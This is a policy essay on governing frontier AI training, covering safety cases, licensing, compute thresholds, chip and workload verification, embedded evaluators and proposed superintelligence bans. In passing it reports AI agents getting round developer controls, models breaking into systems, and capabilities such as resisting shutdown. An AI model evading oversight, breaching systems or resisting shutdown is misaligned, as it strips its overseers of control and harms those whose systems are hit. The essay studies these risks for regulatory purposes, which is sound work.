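The best reason to doubt that anyone can yet judge a whole safety case comes from OpenAI, which says that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An engineer can test a valve until it breaks and expect the next one to fail in much the same way, but a model trained for another month may fail in ways that no earlier version did. This happened in July, when staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had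 not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company suspended access, built new tests based on those failures and then restored limited access. A safety case written before that trial would have omitted the failures, and a reviewer relying on it would probably have missed them too.

Reviewers can therefore reject a bad case more easily than they can confirm a good one. They can check whether a cluster has a live internet connection, whether the monitor covers every tool and whether anyone has tested it on the current version. Such checks might have caught Anthropic's open connection in the spring. If reviewers find nothing wrong, they have ruled out only the kinds of flaw they thought to look for.

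There are also few people who could do the work, and Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire them. He is also wary of private verifiers that depend on the companies they grade, because before the financial crisis banks paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and those agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage debt. He would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, an American body that has long tested how products fail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could help with methods, but having the three largest developers set it up is an obvious problem for its independence.

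Even a perfect reviewer would need a definition of "acceptably safe". Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He would allow training only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage is limited and the company pays for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. A legislature would have to settle this disagreement, or tell an agency to, because engineers can't settle it for the public when other people bear the risk.

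### Licences and the comparison with drugs

The best-known early argument for licensing frontier models is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023). They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, such as penalising companies that broke the rules or requiring a licence for wide deployment and possibly for development. Like METR later, they cited theft and internal use as reasons to regulate development too. But they thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive.

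People often describe such a scheme as a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI. The comparison is useful for training as well as release, because FDA oversight begins while a drug is still being developed. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit its laboratory results and its plan for the trial. The trial may generally begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the agency can halt it once it is under way. The company then runs larger and larger trials before it applies to sell the drug. Under an AI version, a developer would apply before a large training run, report at fixed points during it, and apply again before release.

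*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well approval regulation would work for frontier AI. Under this method, the government sets minimum experiments and grants permission at least partly on the results. The paper finds several ways in which the method suits AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance, while developers keep retraining models and adding tools, so it is hard to say what the agency has approved. Drug regulators usually know roughly what kinds of harm to look for, but nobody can list all the harms a frontier model might cause or reliably estimate their odds. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, while harm from a model can spread to people who never used it. Many companies may also shape an AI product between the first training run and the final user.

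They thought governments should learn from lighter rules and better tests before relying on approval, but they did not rule it out. Some of their objections are weaker for training than for release. A training run is one company's activity on known computers, so it is fairly clear what the licence covers and who is responsible. A licence to handle dangerous pathogens may be a closer model than drug approval, because it controls how a laboratory works rather than judging a finished product. The uncertainty about harm remains, however. A drug trial measures whether patients get better or worse, but developers have no equivalent trial for a loss of control that has never happened.

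Licensing could also protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. A lenient regulator might grant every application after a month of paperwork, which would burden small developers without making anyone much safer. A strict regulator would have to tell good safety cases from bad ones, which no agency has shown it can do.

### The companies' pauses and a withdrawn promise

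The events of 2026 are good evidence that developers can stop a training run without ruining it, though opponents of training rules sometimes suggest otherwise. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and can restart from one of them. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in hacking (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

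OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. The extra monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, it stopped training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models after another agent got round its controls.

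Anthropic also stopped some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it wrote that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

So it would be technically possible to comply with a legal order to stop. It is much less clear that companies will stop when they should. Each of these pauses came after an incident or a worrying test result. The companies chose which work to stop and when to resume, and no outsider had the authority to overrule them.

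Anthropic's record shows that a developer can drop a safety promise. In 2023 it said that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it revised its policy and dropped the promise to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

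The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving the public no safer. But a promise that lapses when a rival is close will not hold when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A binding rule on all developers would remove the excuse that rivals might not stop, at least for companies within the law's reach. Anthropic paused some training in August, six months after it had dropped the promise, so the incidents seem to have influenced its behaviour more than its written policy did.

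### The superintelligence bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that nobody could develop or deploy superintelligent AI. That ban would be permanent, while a pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal body had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

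The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

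Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, is preparing a narrower one, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government has safeguards in place, according to news reports that Crowell & Moring summarise. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that a new agency would have independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Developers who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal charges.

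The sponsors' main argument is that the companies admit they don't fully understand their models and have already lost control of some of them. They say that if a future model could overpower its makers, nobody could correct the mistake, so the law has to be in place before such a model exists. Some people in the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

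*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became unsafe, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. This criticism was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its training pause two weeks earlier, but it is stronger against Anthropic.

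### Would a present model count?

The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill's introduction. The summary from early September covered a system that matched or exceeded human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. Crowell & Moring describe the bill differently, listing criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

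| Wording | Would GPT-6 Astra count? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably, if the comparison is with an average adult |
| Exceeds humans across most domains | Unclear; it depends on which humans and which domains |
| Can disempower humanity | No public test shows that it can |
| Speeds up AI research, breaks into secured systems, resists shutdown | Probably meets the first two in some degree; the third is less clear |

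The early wording is the most troublesome because the summary doesn't specify which human an AI should be compared with. A current frontier model is better than most adults at writing software and answering science questions, and it works in more languages. That is a broad range of tasks by any ordinary meaning. How it compares with a professional who spends months on a project is much less certain, since METR's measurements become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. A prosecutor could read the wording as covering products that millions of people already use, and the new department would then have to supervise their destruction.

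Changing "match" to "exceed" and "a broad range" to "most" helps, but a court would still have to decide what a domain is. If each occupation counts as a domain, a model that does every kind of office work better than people might not qualify because it can't outperform nurses or carpenters. If the law counts only cognitive tasks, the same model would probably qualify.

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's testing bill, S. 2938, uses similar language. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes that language as covering systems that work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and could modify themselves to escape control. Vagueness does less harm in Hawley's bill, where the label mainly leads to closer study, than in the Sanders–Casar bill, where it can lead to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids.

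### Does a coding agent count as self-improvement?

Casar says his bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Khanna describes this as "AI that can train itself" without people, and says nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Lorica asks whether the term would include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline (the software that feeds data to a model and updates its weights) or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result.

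Suppose an agent rewrites a slow part of the training pipeline, an engineer checks the change, and the next model trains 5% faster. On Khanna's description, this isn't self-improvement, because people still decide what to train and how. But by Crowell & Moring's account, the other bill's test is whether a system speeds up AI research. The agent meets that test, and so does most of the AI-assisted work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

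Suppose the agent tries 500 changes to the training method, selects the best ten and starts training its successor, while one employee clicks "approve" each morning. Although the employee decides almost nothing, a company could argue that a ban on systems without human input doesn't apply because a person is still involved. The narrow definition is therefore easy to evade, but the broad one would forbid ordinary programming.

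A workable rule would have to depend on what the people actually decide. One test might be whether someone who understands the changes approved them before the successor's training began and had time to refuse. Lorica sees more promise in requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop the next one, though he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. That requirement would not need a definition of exactly when self-improvement starts, but it would again raise the problem of who can judge the assessment.

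### The objections to a ban

President Trump rejects the aim itself. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that Congress is less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. He may well be right, but legislators also know little about reactor physics, and they handle that by creating expert agencies.

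Long before the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a broader objection in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023). It argued that governments should regulate what AI systems do rather than how they are built, and should define AI carefully so that rules don't cover other software. The point about definitions applies directly to the early wording of the superintelligence ban. Regulating results works well when a harm is visible and the victim can get compensation, but it works badly for the danger that most worries Sanders and Casar, because there may be nobody able to enforce the rule afterwards. Regulating only what systems do also leaves out harm from training itself, which occurred in 2026.

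Others think that talk of catastrophe advertises the industry and distracts from the harm AI does now. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* contrasts this view with the senator's. Many opponents also fear that a pause would let China take the lead. Whether it would depends on whether other countries would agree to similar limits and whether anyone could check that they complied.

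A pause could also stop work that makes AI safer, because researchers need advanced models to study how such models misbehave. OpenAI had this problem in August and prioritized safety research when moving work to its newly secured systems. A law could make a similar exception, but companies would then have a reason to label as much work as possible "safety research."

The moratorium would last until the new department was running and had clear rules, so its length would depend on how quickly the president appointed staff and Congress funded them. A president hostile to the department could prolong the moratorium by leaving it unstaffed, but that would work against an administration that wanted faster development. The risk of a longer pause would also give the industry a strong reason to lobby for a working regulator.

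## Which training runs would be covered, and how compliance could be checked

Every condition on training, from a simple notice requirement to a full ban, needs a definition of the runs it covers and a way for officials to find out that such a run has started. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category, but they agree much less on where that category begins.

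### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the computation in a first training run with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model uses for any one piece of text) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter. Only active parameters count because many large models use just part of the network for each token.

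Take a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is 60% of the American threshold of 10^26, and then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which passes the threshold only if later training counts. It does count under the FRONTIER Act, because section 2 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications to the original run.

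In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only the first training run, because the research linking computation to performance is about first runs, and because developers fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring each version would be a heavy burden. They also argued that later training was too small to matter, usually using about 1% as much computation as the first run and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That last argument is weaker now. By August 2026, OpenAI had a reinforcement-learning run so important that holding it back was a major safety measure. A law that ignored such runs would also encourage developers to stay under the threshold by moving work from the first run to later ones.

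The count for reinforcement learning depends on which steps are treated as training. The model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, at about six. If only the learning counts as training, and the model learns from everything it generates, then three-quarters of the 5 × 10^25 operations count. The total falls to 9.75 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The bill's wording probably covers both steps, but a company in this position would have good reason to argue otherwise. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method of measurement and say that the details hardly matter while the largest runs grow fourfold every year. That is true for most models, but the details do matter for a model that a developer has designed to finish just below the threshold.

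A developer could not reach 10^26 operations by accident. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need to run 40,000 of them for about 13 weeks.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

In February 2025 no known model had crossed 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A threshold that starts above every existing model can still end up too high, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take

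10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years from now. It would be far below the American threshold and only just above the European Union's figure of 10^25.

Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with threefold gains in efficiency each year, this would cut the cost of training an equally capable model by a factor of about 17 in two years, to roughly $4 million, which many small companies could afford.

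Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency, but those advances are the main reason to lower a threshold. If tests showed that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could guide someone through making a nerve agent, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold.

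There are reasons to let an agency raise the threshold but not lower it. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold brings in universities and small firms that may pose little danger and cannot handle much paperwork. Officials may also learn that models just above the threshold are harmless. Barring the agency from lowering the threshold reassures small firms that the agency will not later extend its rules to them.

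Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. If the worry is that the most capable model yet might do something nobody expected, the threshold should rise with the largest runs. At fourfold growth a year, those runs will be 16 times larger in two years, and a fixed threshold would cover them along with many less capable models. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, since the pathogen is just as deadly when better models exist. A single threshold can't do both, and the one Heim and Koessler mention, which automatically stays at a tenth of the largest run to date, would help only with the first worry.

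Lowering the threshold fast enough to catch every dangerous model would also interfere with harmless work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that limits strict enough to stop attacks by miniature AI systems would disrupt a lot of ordinary academic and business work. It concludes that regulators will eventually have to add tests of what models can do.

Recent evidence also indicates that computation explains less of the progress at the frontier than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to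 speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. It used Anthropic's own index, and the finding covers only one company. But if the same is true of other companies, a regulator who watches only computation will underestimate how quickly models are improving.

### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is a "very crude proxy for risk". More computation tends to lower a model's error rate, models with lower error rates tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but none of these links is reliable.

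Their case for using computation anyway is mostly practical. A developer has to estimate how much computation a run will need in order to buy or rent enough chips, so the law can apply before training starts. Evaluations measure danger much better, but they can only be run once a model exists. The number of users could help identify models that matter, but only after release. Computation is also easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model worse.

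They would therefore use a threshold only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration is high enough to justify a full risk assessment.

Even as a filter, the threshold could miss some models that perform like those above it. Better fine-tuning and tools can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in computation would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. With a tenfold gain, a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained on 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, so a regulator concerned about what models trained on 10^26 operations can do would set the threshold near 10^25.

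Regulators also get less warning if progress comes from something other than larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large pretraining runs made the industry fairly easy to watch, because they needed scarce chips and energy and their results were roughly predictable. An improvement in training methods doesn't require a new data centre or a large order of chips.

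A crude threshold does little damage if crossing it triggers only a notice and some tests, because the developer of a harmless model loses just a few weeks of work. The same threshold would be a bad basis for a prison sentence or a moratorium.

### Covering companies instead of models

The law could instead cover companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Dean Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

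The Hugging Face breach illustrates why regulating companies rather than models might work better. Under a law about models, regulators would first have to establish how many operations had gone into the research prototype that did most of the damage, and whether earlier versions counted. A law about companies would already apply to OpenAI's test environments, monitoring and security, whichever model was running. It would also make the calculations about reinforcement learning much less important.

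A threshold based on company size would miss small companies, which can also build dangerous models, especially as costs fall. Size is also a proxy for risk, and a company can be large for reasons unrelated to frontier AI.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. Any company that starts a training run above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending are "very large" and must also undergo outside verification. The bill counts affiliates together, so a company can't avoid these duties by splitting itself up. The companies in this table are invented.

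| Company | Largest run | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large frontier developer |
| Start-up with no product yet | 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Small firm with efficient methods | 4 × 10^25 | $200 million | $300 million | Not covered |
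| Carmaker with self-driving software | 10^24 | $300 billion | $5 billion | Not covered |

A start-up with rich investors could spend years working towards superintelligence without selling anything. Because the bill's test requires both revenue and spending, the start-up would not have to publish a safety framework. The California and New York laws have a similar gap because they depend on annual revenue of $500 million or more. A test based on spending alone would cover the start-up but not a carmaker that has never trained a frontier model.

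Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. Revenue is also an odd measure for a law about risks that arise before a company has a product.

### Reports, records and chips

Officials could check compliance in several ways, but most of the methods that would work without a company's cooperation are not ready.

| Method | What officials could learn | What they would miss | Does it exist yet? |
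|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The size, purpose and safeguards of declared runs | Anything the company hides or does not know | Yes, in limited form in California and the EU |
| Cloud-provider records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Developers' own data centres; what the chips computed | The records exist, but routine checks against developers' reports would be new |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it remotely, and for what | At an early stage |
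| Workload checks | Whether a known cluster ran undeclared jobs | Clusters that nobody has declared | In research |
| Evaluators inside companies | How a company trains, tests and uses its models, including unreleased ones | Other companies; anything the access agreement excludes | Since October 2026 at Anthropic |

Company reports are the cheapest method. A penalty for lying gives companies a reason to be honest, but it doesn't help when a company doesn't know about a problem. Anthropic did not know about its models' three break-ins until it searched its records. The audit in the FRONTIER Act is a partial remedy. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

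Cloud companies could provide an independent check. They know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and Heim and Koessler point out that they can verify this without seeing the customer's code or data. But the records give only an upper limit on the computation used. Suppose a developer reports a run of 6 × 10^25 operations, and its cloud provider's records show a million chip-weeks on A100s. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The report is accurate if the chips did useful work at 32% of full speed, but at 53% the run was over the threshold. Both rates are plausible for a large run, so the records alone can't show whether the run was under the threshold. A provider may also struggle to tell training from ordinary use of a model, and some of the largest developers own their data centres.

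A server in a known place can check how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because even at the speed of light a signal could not travel further and back in that time. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. In November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau and colleagues. That could expose smuggling, but a customer in another country could still rent a chip and use it remotely without moving it.

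Checks under an international agreement would have to be very thorough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the technical options, says that all computation above the level that makes a violation possible needs verification. Suppose a country has a million chips as fast as the A100 and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about a year at full speed, and would reach a limit of 10^25 in little more than five weeks. The survey covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards, and considers what might be technically possible, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles and what governments would accept.

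Workload checks would show what the known chips had been doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a company or country that wants to prove to an inspector that its cluster ran no undeclared jobs. The inspector gets a fingerprint, a short code calculated from data, of everything that goes into or out of the cluster. If the declared jobs don't account for all the traffic, something else was running. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, which matters because each side might suspect the other of tampering with it. The paper doesn't cover which jobs should be legal or how to judge whether a declared job obeys the rules, but the method would provide raw evidence for that judgement.

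These methods do not yet amount to a working system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared how ready they are with how useful they would be for checking compliance with a treaty. Most of the methods that suit a treaty well still need research or are speculative, and those that governments could deploy now would be of limited use for one. This matters less for domestic rules, because a government with courts, whistleblowers and the power to demand documents doesn't have to rely on the chips for all its evidence.

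### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

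Evaluators inside a company can learn things that chip tracking cannot reveal, such as why a run started, what worried the staff and whether anyone ignored an alarm. By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Without the architecture, it is harder to check whether a run crosses a compute threshold, because evaluators don't know the number of active parameters and so would have to use chip records or rely on the company's own figures.

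Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how useful such access is, though it was separate from this scheme. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It learned about three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October.

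METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low but, unlike the company, found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator with only Anthropic's published report would have had little chance of noticing this.

The public cannot easily check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His second reason is a good one for withholding the evidence from competitors, since a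 safety review should not speed up AI research, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a government that could keep it confidential.

The comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on authority and independence. Bank supervisors work for the state, have legal powers and can act on evidence that the public never sees. Evaluators inside AI companies can do little more than report, and experts told Reuters that their independence was in doubt because the companies choose them. A law could have a public agency appoint the evaluators and receive their full findings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

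### Would the work move abroad?

Opponents of national rules on training say that the work will move abroad, or that Chinese companies will overtake American ones that obey the rules. The evidence for the first claim is weaker.

An American company would gain little under the FRONTIER Act by training its models in another country. The bill applies to any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model or begun to, wherever the data centre is. To escape the bill, the company would have to move its business, give up American customers, and find somewhere else with enough chips, electricity and skilled staff. Congress can reach a foreign company with no American business only indirectly, mainly through chips.

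American chip controls could slow such a company down, but they have been leaky. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records released in November, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it has halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If each chip matched an A100 and ran at a third of full speed, together they could perform 10^26 operations in less than two weeks. Approving sales on that scale makes it hard for the American government to argue that rules on training would give China the lead.

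The government has since closed some gaps. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them.

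How much a slowdown would hurt American companies' competitive position depends on how far ahead they are. Suppose the best freely downloadable foreign model is nine months behind the best American one. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's in August, would use up about 5% of that lead. If the American companies worked at three-quarters of their normal speed for a year, they would lose three months of it. If they stopped for a year and nobody else did, they would fall behind.

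If METR's figure is right and applies to other leading laboratories, they have more room to slow down than this. A company that improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before could return to its old pace and keep its lead over any competitor that has not also sped up. Slowing the leaders may also slow their followers, since some train their models on the leaders' outputs. Amodei wants tighter controls on that practice, model theft and chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

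The size of the real lead is disputed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to open models that reason well with a fraction of the computation their predecessors used. Both could be right for now. But every gain in efficiency weakens chip controls, so any slowdown that relies on them will get riskier the longer it lasts.

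### Agreements to slow down

Companies could agree among themselves to go more slowly, and some of their leaders seem willing to. Amodei's essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his call for a slowdown. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The supporters may not all have meant the same thing by slowing down. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not reduce the dangers of internal use, and it would widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can see.

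thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Anthropic's position for a different reason. Anthropic says that staying near the front lets it pull other companies towards better safety practices, but thezvi answers that it also pushes them to race towards superintelligence.

An agreement between competitors to delay their products could be illegal, because competition law generally forbids companies to restrict output together. In June Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under it, companies could coordinate a delay in training, testing or release to reduce listed security risks if they first gave written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. These risks include help with weapons, loss of control and autonomous self-improvement. The public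 would not see the notices, and either agency could ask a court to stop the arrangement.

Companies might still hesitate to use the exemption. It is only a defence, so a company could still be sued and would then have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. That would be difficult for two companies that also profit when nobody overtakes them. The proposal's clause on information sharing rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets but doesn't mention coordinated delays. A company that didn't want to slow down could also refuse to join. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would bind that company too, and the others wouldn't need to negotiate with one another.

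An agreement between countries faces all of these problems and has no court to settle them. Steven Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but will struggle to control its development worldwide, partly because verification would be fundamentally harder than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. The work on chips and workloads supports him for now, but the problem may not be permanent, because several of the methods that suit a treaty need ordinary engineering rather than a scientific breakthrough.

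The most detailed model for a treaty is a draft published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and ban some research. The training limits would be easier to verify than the research ban, because a large run needs many chips, while a researcher with a good idea may need only a few. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines one way to evade such limits, which is to spread a run over many sites. This could defeat inspectors who watch only the largest data centres, but would be much harder to do if they tracked every chip.

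The two governments have not agreed to anything close to this. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Chinese state media had been hostile to his plan, and the Global Times, according to Alberto, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". The accusation points to a real difficulty, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it chips. An incident channel is possible despite this, because it serves both sides and needs no inspectors. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because China would have to open its data centres to inspection while the United States kept its lead and its chip controls.

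## Conditions on release and the power to withdraw a model

A government that cannot limit training abroad can still set conditions on the models companies offer to its own people. Some apply on the day of release, and others last as long as anyone uses the model. How well these conditions work depends on where the model runs. When customers use the developer's service, every request passes through computers the developer controls, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy.

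| Condition | When the developer runs the model | When anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The developer admits vetted customers first and widens access later | Everyone can get the model at once |
| Required safeguards | Filters block dangerous requests, and the developer can tighten them overnight | Users can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing |
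| Monitoring | The developer searches its own records for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Incident reports | The developer reports what it finds | The developer learns of an incident only if someone tells it |
| Repeated audits | Auditors examine the company, the current model and its record in use | Auditors can examine the company, but not what users have done with the model |
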